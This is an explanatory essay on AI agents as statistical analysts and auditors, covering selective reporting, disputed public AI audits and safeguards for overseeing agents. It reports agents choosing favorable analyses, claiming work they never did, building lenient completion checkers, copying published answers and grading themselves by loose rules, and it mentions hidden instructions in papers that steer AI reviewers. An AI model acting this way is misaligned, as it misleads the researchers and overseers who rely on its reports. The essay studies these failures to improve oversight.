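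Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01. If the human results were random draws from the agents' set, 5% would be expected to fall below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human researchers.

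The excess over 5%, about 76 analyses, could have other causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme because there were no similar agent analyses to compare them with. The 897 analyses are also far from independent. Each team contributed about 21 on average, so four teams with unusual methods could have produced the whole excess.

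### Who supplies the comparison

An unusual analysis can be correct. If one researcher notices a miscoded variable that everyone else missed, the only correct analysis may have a tiny m-value. And if every agent makes the same bad assumption, a wrong result will look typical. The m-value also doesn't measure how strong the evidence for an effect is.

The m-value depends heavily on the agents that supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an unusual negative result look ordinary without any change to the data. In the example with 200 analyses, suppose such agents add 100 more, of which 30 are at least as negative as the claim. The one-sided m-value rises from 0.03 to 0.12. Someone who wanted to protect a finding could choose personas that make it look ordinary, so an auditor should settle on the models and prompts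 before calculating anything, and publish them.

The m-value builds on multiverse analysis, the practice of running many specifications and showing all the results. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about a paper on multiverse analysis, says the practice has helped researchers recognize how arbitrary results can be and can also be a valuable rhetorical tool. Because the m-value is a single number, it is even easier to use rhetorically than a chart of every result.

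When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the new set gave nearly the same ranking of the human analyses as the original (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the analyses, but high agreement is easy to reach because most analyses are above that threshold in both. If each set put 13.5% of the analyses below 0.05, about a quarter of those below it in one set would not be below it in the other.

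Newer models may change the comparison more, because personas may no longer push agents into different parts of the range, which was their purpose in Agentic Bootstrap. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment and got a similar split with the original model, Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file Miao and colleagues shared assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They rebuilt the file, and the Sonnet 4.6 result held with both versions. They suspect the mistake arose when the file was prepared for sharing, after the original analysis.

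### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent and give it the same task again with different data, which is impossible with a human researcher. Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage reports an effect on teenagers with p = 0.03. The p-value needs no correction if the agent would have reported on teenagers whatever the data showed, but it overstates the evidence if the agent would have switched to adults whenever the result for teenagers was weak.

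To measure selective analysis, researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's saved code on each. They sort the subsamples into favorable ones, where the original analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and unfavorable ones. Fresh agents then receive the original instructions and one subsample each, with no sign that they are part of a replay. After finishing, each agent describes the model and hypothesis it chose, and only then compares them with the original agent's. Sorting before replaying saves money because, in some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code.

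The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the reported p-value, and let "selected" mean that the agent reports this particular analysis. Then

Pr(p ≤ t given selected) = Pr(p ≤ t) × Pr(selected given p ≤ t) / Pr(selected).

If there is no true effect, a valid p-value falls at or below t with probability t, so the first term on the right is simply t. The remaining ratio is called λ. It is the chance of selection when the result looks favorable, divided by the overall chance of selection. The corrected p-value is therefore

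t × λ.

If the agent selects the analysis in 60% of favorable datasets and 30% of all datasets, λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. An agent that ignores the results has a λ of 1, and its p-value stays the same. If the agent selects the analysis only when the result is favorable, λ is 1/t and the corrected p-value is 1.

The auditor deliberately replays favorable subsamples more often than they would occur by chance, so the overall rate at which the agent selects the analysis has to be a weighted average across the replays. In this example, favorable subsamples together get 3% of the weight and unfavorable ones get 97%. An overall rate of 30% therefore means that the agent selected the analysis in about 29% of unfavorable subsamples.

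Gunsilius and colleagues checked the method with selection rules they had written. They gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and welfare attitudes and told it which rule to follow. On the full data, all three rules below led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026.

| Rule the agent followed | λ | Corrected p | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
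| Report the most negative result on the menu | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

A reader would see the same estimate and p-value each time. Under the last rule, the agent kept the regression in 198 of 200 favorable subsamples but only 9 of 200 unfavorable ones, so the regression's p-value of 0.026 is very weak evidence.

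### Tests with and without a real effect

For the main test, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job-support program. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. The rates already given for Claude Opus 5.5 (54%) and GPT-6.1-Sol (88%) come from these trials. Given the same request for one compelling finding, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant result 74% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

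They tested the correction on Luna's results, counting a finding as significant only if the upper 95% bound on its corrected p-value was below 0.05. They also tested it on data from three real studies, on workplace wellness, mothers' finances and ethical shopping, using treatments that could not have had any effect. In further simulations, the job program did raise employment. The last column gives the rate for a single test chosen before seeing the data.

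| Data | Luna's own p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated program, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% |
| Three real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% |
| Program raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Program raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The 5.1% rate comes from five results out of 99, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Even so, the correction clearly removed most of the false findings. It needed 640 replays per dataset because Luna rarely chose the same analysis twice. Luna returned to its original choice in 10.1% of favorable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavorable ones. The median λ was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

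In 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method could not estimate λ and treated the finding as not significant. This is correct when there is no effect, but the same rule can discard a real effect. Sensitivity in the third row also fell because, in 12 of the same 99 datasets, Luna chose to report an outcome that the program didn't affect.

Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searching, which would take much less computation than hundreds of replays. On the data with no effect, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a correction to nearly all their significant findings, and Luna to 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave it in the opening.

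Agents also have trouble deciding how much to correct. In the minimum-wage application, Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and used a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from six to 194. Such a count leaves out the analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different, and correcting for it can penalize a choice that hardly depended on the results. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053 for the same finding.

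### Minimum wages and immigration

The minimum-wage data come from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and Pennsylvania had not. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. Luna reported that the increase had added about 2.97 employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The original study's main regression estimated a gain of 2.30 employees per restaurant, with p = 0.055.

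In about 3,000 replays, Luna chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavorable ones. This gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The selection happened through the choice of how to measure employment. Luna chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

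By contrast, in 97.1% of its replays Sonnet 5.5 did not lead with the most statistically compelling result, and its λ was 1.00. Its reported p-value of 0.041 was the weakest of the four models tested, but it needed no correction and was the only one to stay significant under the stricter test. Sonnet named Card and Krueger's study in 18.7% of replays, and recognizing it might have made the model more careful, but λ was still only 1.01 when the origin of the data was disguised. However, the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect, so an auditor can't assume that an agent's λ on one task will hold on another.

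In the immigration application, Luna was preparing a brief for a group that favors more open immigration. It tried six measures of welfare support, all of which gave negative estimates, and led with support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A 10-point higher immigrant share was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123). Luna had written during the search that trying the other outcomes was not "a result-driven decision", but replay gave a λ of 2.42, which contradicts this. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and its upper bound stayed below 0.05.

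The m-value for the same finding was 0.23, based on 811 analyses from 60 Luna runs, so the result was not unusual. Luna chose the analysis partly for its result, but many other analyses gave results at least as negative, so both measurements can be right. Neither measurement shows whether immigration reduces support for welfare, because countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways the regression doesn't control for.

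### What the correction assumes

The correction requires the ratio λ to be about the same in the subsamples as in the full data. The proof covers subsamples whose share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Each subsample contained a tenth of the participants in the simulations, but more than a third of the data in the minimum-wage study (150 of 410 restaurants) and the immigration study (16 of 46 countries). Luna chose its original immigration analysis in 13 of 20 reruns (65%) on the full data, compared with 16% of replays on favorable subsamples. This difference doesn't invalidate the correction, which requires only that λ be stable, but it suggests that Luna behaves differently when it sees fewer countries.

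The saved program must also run the test that the agent describes, and the agent must correctly judge whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and suggest having a stronger model check a weaker one's matches. This is a lot to assume in an audit, where the agent's accuracy may itself be in doubt. The original test must be valid too, because multiplying its p-value by λ won't correct for the wrong standard errors.

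Finally, replaying the agent measures all of the selection only if the requester writes the prompt before seeing the data and doesn't change it afterward. If someone reads a first result, asks for another look at older workers and publishes the second answer, replay can't measure the part of the selection that person did. The same applies to a partisan who orders 20 audits and keeps the harshest. Replay also can't be used on an old paper written by people, because nobody can rerun their choices. An m-value can still be calculated for such a paper, since it needs only the reported result and the data.

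### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results, prevents the selective analysis that replay is meant to correct. If the plan leaves the agent no choices, λ is 1 and the ordinary p-value is valid. Preregistration also takes less computation than replay, and it is more likely to detect a real effect when the planned test is a good one, as it was in the simulations where the job program raised employment. The planned test in those simulations targeted employment, but a researcher might not have guessed that the program would change that outcome.

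*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for preregistering studies in which AI agents are the participants. It warns that without preregistration, the field could accumulate findings that look robust but come from unacknowledged specification search. The same risks, including switching outcomes and reporting only some of the results, arise when the agent is the analyst.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that a complete plan gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. An agent that explores the data may find a coding error or a better measure that nobody anticipated. Splitting the data is a compromise. The agent can explore one part and test its idea on the other, but the test is less sensitive because it uses only part of the data.

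An audit of a published claim needs less flexibility than open-ended research because the paper has already named the effect. The auditor can fix the main test, the rule for the verdict and the number of runs before the agent opens the data, then let the agent explore and report the exploratory results separately. This plan still protects less against selective analysis than one made before anyone had seen the data, because an auditor who has read the paper, or the arguments about it, may know which specifications make the finding disappear.

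## AI audits in public disputes

People have begun to use AI audits to attack research in public arguments. In October 2026, an anonymous author published an audit that listed more than 2,000 problems in the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. In November, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer said Claude had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Neither audit went through a journal, and both spread quickly on social media.

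### The Saez and Zucman audit

Saez and Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, who study inequality, tax evasion and wealth taxes. Their estimates matter in politics. A health workers' union got a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth onto California's November 2026 ballot. They said they had advised the union in a newspaper essay excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Saez and Zucman* (2026). Saez was not paid for his advice, as Boll, Saez and Zucman disclose in *California Billionaires* (2026).

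The audit has no named author. Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, linked to it on 28 October, six days before the election. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for a "radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's research and the related policy arguments. Elon Musk then amplified the post on X.

Two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper without seeing each other's work. They recomputed the headline numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from the original tax and survey data. They also checked whether the cited sources supported the text. A third agent tried to refute every problem they flagged, dropped those it refuted, and graded the rest by how far they undermined the paper's main claim. It also looked for problems both auditors had missed, but the published description includes no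 check of the problems it added.

The audit that Cowen publicized lists 2,035 problems in 138 papers, or about 15 per paper. It rates 147 of these problems as serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers have at least one serious problem. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reported instead that 69% had at least one issue. That can't be right if "issue" means a problem of any kind, because papers without a serious problem often have more than a dozen smaller ones.

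Zucman replied the next day, calling the audit's promotion a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a phrase for people who denied the harms of smoking. He also said that the code and data behind his work with Saez are public and that other researchers have scrutinized the work for years. Kelkar (2026), a Berkeley colleague of Zucman and Saez, recounts the exchange in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*. In the replies that Kelkar describes, Zucman doesn't address any individual flag.

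The audit itself was much less open. Kelkar reports that its author had shared no data or code as of 16 November. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who is otherwise hopeful about AI audits, thought this was reason enough to ignore it. Readers could see the surviving flags, but not the agents' full instructions or the number of flags the third agent had rejected. An earlier version of the audit's page is also online. The totals Cowen quoted on 28 October match those on the newer page, so any revision since then has not changed the headline counts.

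### What kinds of problem the agents found

The audit grades problems by seriousness, which doesn't show whether the authors made a mistake or a choice the agents criticized. The table sorts some of the flags by kind.

| Kind of problem | Flag | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data or calculation | A monthly wealth series puts the March 2020 stock-market crash in January and makes it too mild | Comparing the series with share prices |
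| Data or calculation | A UK revenue estimate applies a much lower existing tax rate to some rich households than the study it cites | Reading the cited study and recomputing |
| Documentation | The agents could not rebuild one paper's numbers from the public files | Getting the missing files or steps from the authors |
| Method | One paper assigns all corporate tax to shareholders, and government agencies assign part of it to others | No calculation alone |
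| Method | A Danish study credits a savings response to a cash payment, although the same savings limit also governs a health subsidy | Data that separate the two benefits |

The audit's front page shows four flags per paper. None of the 20 flags for the five newest papers identifies a faulty line of code, although the misplaced crash may come from one. Most concern assumptions, comparisons or wording. For instance, one objection is that a paper dismisses the standard arguments against wealth taxes without examining some of them. These five papers are a small and unrepresentative part of the 138, but they show that the "2,035 errors" are not all bugs.

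The UK flag is among the easiest to check. Tippet and Zucman estimated the revenue from a tax that would bring what very rich households pay up to 2% of their wealth. They assumed that everyone worth over £100 million currently pays 0.2%, which leaves 1.8% to collect. In the study they cite, people worth £100 million to £1 billion pay 1.2%, which would leave only 0.8%. Using that study's rates, the agents put the revenue at about £8 billion instead of £10 billion. That is right only if those households supply about £3.6 billion of the original £10 billion, which Tippet and Zucman could quickly confirm or deny. Their working paper dates from July 2026, so Zucman's defense that researchers have examined the work for years hardly applies to it.

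The agents also flagged a statistical mistake that rerunning the code would never reveal. Zucman and others concluded in a July 2026 paper that after 2013, getting richer was no longer linked to sending money to tax havens. The agents objected that the paper included no test of whether the change was statistically significant. For example, if the link were 0.10 before 2013 and 0.04 afterward, each with a standard error of 0.04, the first estimate would be significant and the second would not. But the difference of 0.06 would have a standard error of about 0.057, so it could easily be due to chance. The agents acknowledged that the pattern pointed the same way in every version of the analysis.

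The audit may be at its strongest on *Real-Time Inequality*, a paper about estimating inequality before full tax data arrive. Early estimates that its authors published during the pandemic showed inequality before taxes and benefits barely changing. According to the audit, the later tax data showed large gains for the top 1% and losses for the bottom half. *Real-Time Inequality* describes the method as accurate in recessions without mentioning this discrepancy. If the agents' numbers are right, this is a serious omission, whatever one thinks about inequality. The agents also found that the early estimates were accurate about the effect of government aid.

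Economists disagree about how much of the corporate tax falls on shareholders and how much on workers, for example through lower pay. Saez and Zucman (2026) assign all of it to shareholders and find that the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950. The agents calculated that the fall would be about 8 to 10 points under government agencies' method of dividing the tax, and they listed this as the paper's main problem. But they also listed, as a separate problem, that the paper gives 7 points as the result of the agencies' method. Saez and Zucman had therefore told readers that the method matters, and their figure implies a larger effect than the agents' estimate does.

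The agents' arithmetic on this point is also imprecise. They attribute "roughly a fifth to a third" of the fall to the accounting choice, but 3 to 5 points out of 13 is 23% to 38%. Rounding may explain the difference, but the agents might have listed the same discrepancy as a minor error if they had found it in a paper by Saez and Zucman.

### What the headline percentages leave out

The audit's most damaging finding is probably that 97% of the moderate and major problems with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim (703, versus 19 that understate it). Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so the imbalance could mean that Saez, Zucman and their co-authors lean toward the results they favor.

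The 97% figure could also come from the agents' grading, which was based on how far each problem undermined the paper's main claim. An error that makes a claim too weak doesn't undermine it, so it would tend to get a low grade or go unnoticed. The author could have tested this by running the same agents with the same instructions on papers that find less inequality. If 97% of the problems there also overstated the papers' claims, the figure would reflect the audit more than the economists.

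The 69% also needs a comparison. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a rough one, an exercise by The Economist and Refine, a research-checking firm. They took 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several frontier models reviewed the papers, and a person briefly checked them for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, almost three times as many per paper as the Saez and Zucman audit, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

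The gap between 10% and 69% has several possible explanations. Saez and Zucman's papers may be unusually bad. Many of them are also working papers, and a problem that materially changes a headline number may not count as grave by Refine's standard. Refine's human reviewer may also have removed false alarms that an AI adjudicator would have kept. Nobody can separate these explanations until someone runs the same procedure on both sets of papers.

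### A dispute that predates AI

Economists disputed these estimates long before agents could audit them. Tax returns capture only part of national income, so anyone estimating the top 1%'s share has to decide who received the rest. Gerald Auten and David Splinter allocated that income differently from Thomas Piketty, Saez and Zucman, and found a much smaller rise in inequality.

The critics' main argument concerns income that people fail to report. In a summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter calls it the most consequential difference between the two sets of estimates and argues that his and Auten's way of allocating it agrees with special audit studies. Saez and Zucman reply in *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality* that Auten and Splinter mistake legally untaxed business profits of the top 1% for tax evasion, then assign that income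 to the bottom 99% because they misread data from random tax audits.

*Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, August 2026) traces three-quarters of the gap to eight differences in method. For pretax income, the largest is the treatment of partnership income. An agent that has read this literature can flag each difference and repeat the flag for every paper that uses the same estimates. A few old disagreements could therefore account for many of the 2,035 problems.

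The human dispute at least changed some estimates. Splinter acknowledged that Saez and Zucman had revised their retirement income figures partly in response to his and Auten's criticism, though he thought the revision was incomplete. Kelkar judged that nothing had been gained from the 2026 dispute.

In May 2026, before the audit appeared, Hoces de la Guardia also openly checked a related paper. In *Reproduction of: California Billionaires*, he rebuilt the spreadsheet behind the California wealth-tax estimates in R and compared it with the original cell by cell, publishing the work under his own name, section by section. This kind of check can find a broken formula, but it keeps the original assumptions about how billionaires would respond to the tax, so an accurately reproduced estimate can still be open to a serious and valid objection. Of the four audit flags shown for the UK paper, the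 only major one concerns this kind of assumption.

### The astrophysics audit

Handmer says his project, which used Claude Opus 5.5, indexed about 150,000 astrophysics papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that the project had checked only 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. The project had screened 50,269 papers for retractions, text shared with other papers, leftover chatbot phrases and similar warning signs, and this screening found very little wrong.

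The 872 errors come from those 659 papers, so the proper denominator is 659. That gives 1.3 major errors per paper, which would be alarming if the errors were real. Dividing by 50,000 instead gives fewer than two errors per hundred papers, which may lead someone to think the field is in good shape.

Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers. His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the flags on papers he already knew. The first flag on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies depends on their mass and changes over cosmic time. Astronomers infer these amounts in distant galaxies from the light, using one of several calibrations that give different answers. Claude objected that the paper's simulations match the observations only if one uses different calibrations for different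 periods.

Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, so he didn't consider it an error. He found Claude's proposed correction barely readable. It also relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that the audit marks as critical of the 2015 claim, so he had some reason to side with Claude. Durrett's wording suggests that the flag had only a "moderate" grade, although it heads a list advertised as major errors.

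The fourth flag concerns a 2018 paper about modeling exploding stars. A simulated explosion pushes on the gas around it, and the pushes in opposite directions should cancel out. Claude objected that the method multiplies each push by its own factor, which would break the exact balance that the paper claims. For example, pushes of +10 and −10 cancel, but multiplying them by 1.2 and 1.5 gives +12 and −15, which don't. Adding up the momentum in the code would show whether the published method breaks the balance. No such test could settle the first flag, which is about how to describe imperfect agreement with the data.

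Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own mistakes and that people are now spending their time correcting it. The examples only partly support his first conclusion. Torrey looked at a few flags on papers he happened to know, which is enough to show that the list is unreliable but not to estimate how much of it is wrong. For that, specialists would need to judge a random sample of the flags. Until then, most of the list remains unverified, and the researchers named on it face a public accusation that may be mistaken.

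### The vote-by-mail test

In January 2026, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall asked Claude Code to reproduce a published study of voting by mail and extend it with newer data. By Hall's account, reposted in Pidjin News' *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research*, the agent took less than an hour to make a plan, collect data from the web, run the regressions and write up the results with tables and figures.

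Graham Straus, a PhD candidate, then audited the agent's work. According to the description of *The future of empirical research in the age of AI*, a podcast episode with both researchers, Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly and collected the new data with very high accuracy. Hall, who had ordered the work, published the check with Straus, so it wasn't entirely independent. But both put their names to it, and it assessed the agent's accuracy, not the original authors' honesty.

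The extension needed Straus's checking more than the reproduction did. Anyone can compare a reproduced coefficient with the one printed in the paper, but the paper has no figures to compare with new election data, so someone has to go back to the sources to check that the agent copied them correctly. This checking doesn't scale as easily as the agent's work. The workflow built by Schwartz and colleagues has already produced extensions of 923 economics articles, and examining each of them as Straus examined one would take a great deal of labor.

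This test is only loosely comparable to the other two cases, because it covered one study and nobody had much to lose if the agent found nothing wrong. But it shows that an agent can do the mechanical part of an audit very well on a politically sensitive subject, so the trouble with the larger audits can't simply be that agents can't do this work.

### Errors that reviewers had missed

Zucman is right that his field has discussed his work for years, but work can be discussed without being checked. Reviewers seldom have time to read thousands of lines of code, and authors rarely return to a paper after publishing it. Agents can read the code and revisit published papers at a price almost anyone can afford.

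In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a 2023 paper he co-wrote, in a calculation he had long doubted. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the paper misdescribed part of the structure used in a proof. Five flags is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true rate of correct flags as low as about half. But he checked each flag before publishing anything, so a false one would have wasted some of his time without harming anyone else's reputation.

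*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey. A researcher wrote N(0, 2) in a model, meaning a bell curve with a variance of 2. The program Stan treats the second number as a standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. The code runs without an error, and to a reviewer it appears to match the paper. An agent that recognizes both conventions can catch the mismatch in seconds.

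The exercise by The Economist and Refine suggests that such errors are common even in the best journals. If one in ten recently accepted papers has a grave error, referees are accepting many papers that could be fixed before publication. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a February post on a widely read statistics blog, predicted a dramatic change in how closely people examine papers, and suggested that large replication projects that used to take years might become a graduate student's summer work.

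### The cost of accusing and the cost of answering

After the fall in prices that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured, finding a possible error costs far less than responding to it. Nobody has published the cost of the Saez and Zucman audit, but a rough estimate is possible. At $50 per paper, auditing 138 papers would cost $6,900. If an author needs half an hour per flag to find the passage, rerun the code and write a reply, 2,035 flags would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. At $100 an hour, the replies would cost about $100,000, roughly 15 times as much as the audit.

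Half an hour is also optimistic for the flags that matter most. A wrong tax rate might take ten minutes to fix, but the argument over unreported income has already spanned several papers. Most of the newest papers in the audit have authors besides Saez and Zucman, so much of the work would fall on co-authors who have no part in the public dispute.

A long list is also hard to refute in public. If Torrey disproves one flag, 871 remain, and he would have to disprove 72 before the headline's "more than 800" became false. The total can be repeated in a sentence, but anyone rebutting it has to explain what a calibration is. Researchers who ignore the list may seem to have no answer, and those who answer only the weak flags may seem evasive.

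Pielke and Kelkar disagree about where this leads. Pielke expects a "replication revolution" and wants auditors to open their own work to the same scrutiny. He used Claude to update his 1999 analysis and found that parts of the job still needed expert judgment. Kelkar thinks such audits could be very good for science if researchers use them cooperatively. If researchers use them against one another, he expects more papers and counter-audits than anyone can sort through. The cases so far fit Kelkar's distinction fairly well. Castillo-Ramirez corrected his own paper's proof with an agent's help, and Hall got an updated study, but the two hostile audits have mostly produced arguments about the audits.

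The imbalance may shrink, because authors can use agents too. Cowen's November post also quotes research by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the human judgment needed to find one. If the same holds for empirical work, agents should be especially useful to someone who already has a list of alleged errors to check. Saez and Zucman could have an agent test all 2,035 flags against their own files in a few days. But they would want the flags to fail, so a skeptical reader would have no more reason to trust their agent's verdicts than those of the anonymous audit.

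## Overseeing an audit made by an agent

Agents can produce audits faster than people can check them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes groups of agents that produced, in a few weeks, more notes, drafts, proofs and code than the researchers running them expected to review in months. It also cites a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those whose work AI speeds up use over a quarter of the time they gain to check its output. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight software projects, mostly in biology, where much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

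### What people add

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Abel Brodeur of the Institute for Replication and his colleagues used a randomized trial to test the value of human involvement. The trial took place at seven one-day events in 2024, where 288 researchers formed 103 small teams. The organizers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT freely, or let ChatGPT lead. Members of AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article or look at its code and data themselves.

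Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, search for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced the results with only small changes, such as new file paths.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
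| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

A major error is one that could affect the estimates behind the paper's claims. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams that worked without it. They may have relied on it too much, but among the assisted teams, those that used it least found fewer errors than those that used it most (a difference that could be due to chance). Results also varied among the human-only teams, some of which found many errors and others few or none.

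People missed most of the errors too. Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors, and the trial's regression results imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%. A person who spends a day with the files and then approves an agent's audit will probably miss much of what the agent missed.

The 37% is out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. No later trial seems to have repeated the comparison with coding agents. Benchmarks such as the one by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues test newer agents working alone, so they can't show whether a person working with the agent would find more or fewer errors.

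### Agents checking their own work

Agents often misjudge whether their own work is complete. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that researchers in those fields had proposed. A judge running GPT-6 Astra then checked each of the 135 new papers against its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check.

In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the judgments, gives examples of typical failures, such as a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320. Each paper had to pass about 18 criteria, and failing one was enough to fail the paper.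 But this strictness explains few of the failures, since 104 papers would still fail if passing required only 90% of the criteria.

GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The model then built a completion checker from the script's list, so the checker counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned runs had never started.

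These agents were writing new research, but an auditing agent could make the same mistake by comparing its finished tables with a list of the tables it had attempted. The list of claims to check should come from the disputed paper and be written before the agent runs anything.

### Eight safeguards

An overseer can catch many of these faults without redoing the audit.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
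|---|---|---|
| Hide the published result | The agent copies a number or works toward it | The agent may remember a famous paper |
| Fix the decision rule first | The verdict shifts to suit the requester | A lax rule passes almost anything |
| Log every specification | The agent reports the best of many analyses | The log doesn't show why the agent chose one |
| Tie each number to an output file | The number is invented or belongs to another analysis | The analysis may be wrong |
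| Require a runnable test for each flag | The criticism is plausible but false | Many disputes over method have no decisive test |
| Use different model families | Similar models share blind spots | The models may disagree, and either could be right |
| Have people check a random sample of flags | Nobody knows how many flags are false | The sample can't reveal missed errors |
| Let the authors reply before publication | The auditor lacks information that the authors have | The authors have a stake in the answer |

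### Before the agent starts

Hiding the paper from the agent prevents the kind of copying that occurred on SocSci-Repro-Bench, where Claude Code gave false answers to impossible tasks only when it could read the published results. It also keeps the agent from following instructions hidden in the paper. Torres points to cases, reported by Retraction Watch, in which published figures contained concealed instructions that could steer AI reviewers.

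But an agent has to read a paper to compare its text with its code. The overseer can therefore have one agent produce its estimates without the paper and save them, then have a second agent read the paper and search for errors.

Setting the decision rule early works only if the rule is strict enough. Hans and Bilionis built a workflow in which an agent lists a paper's claims and writes down how it will judge each one before comparing results. Software outside the agent marks a claim as matched only if the files contain a recorded run, a comparison with the paper and an entry in the final report.

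Hans and Bilionis had Codex, running GPT-5.4, apply the workflow three times to each of four machine-learning papers. Codex listed 158 claims and marked all of them as matched. Hans and Bilionis then checked 39 numerical results against error limits they had based on the original papers. Two results exceeded their limits, one with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%. Codex had marked both as matched because its own rules were looser.

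The rules also varied between runs. For one paper, Codex chose the same type of rule in all three runs for only five of 11 claims, and it sometimes required a numerical match in one run but only a similar pattern in another. Writing the rule down first stopped Codex from changing it after a bad result, but Codex still set its own standard. Hans and Bilionis didn't test an agent without the workflow, so the experiment doesn't show how much the workflow improved the results.

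### Recording what the agent did

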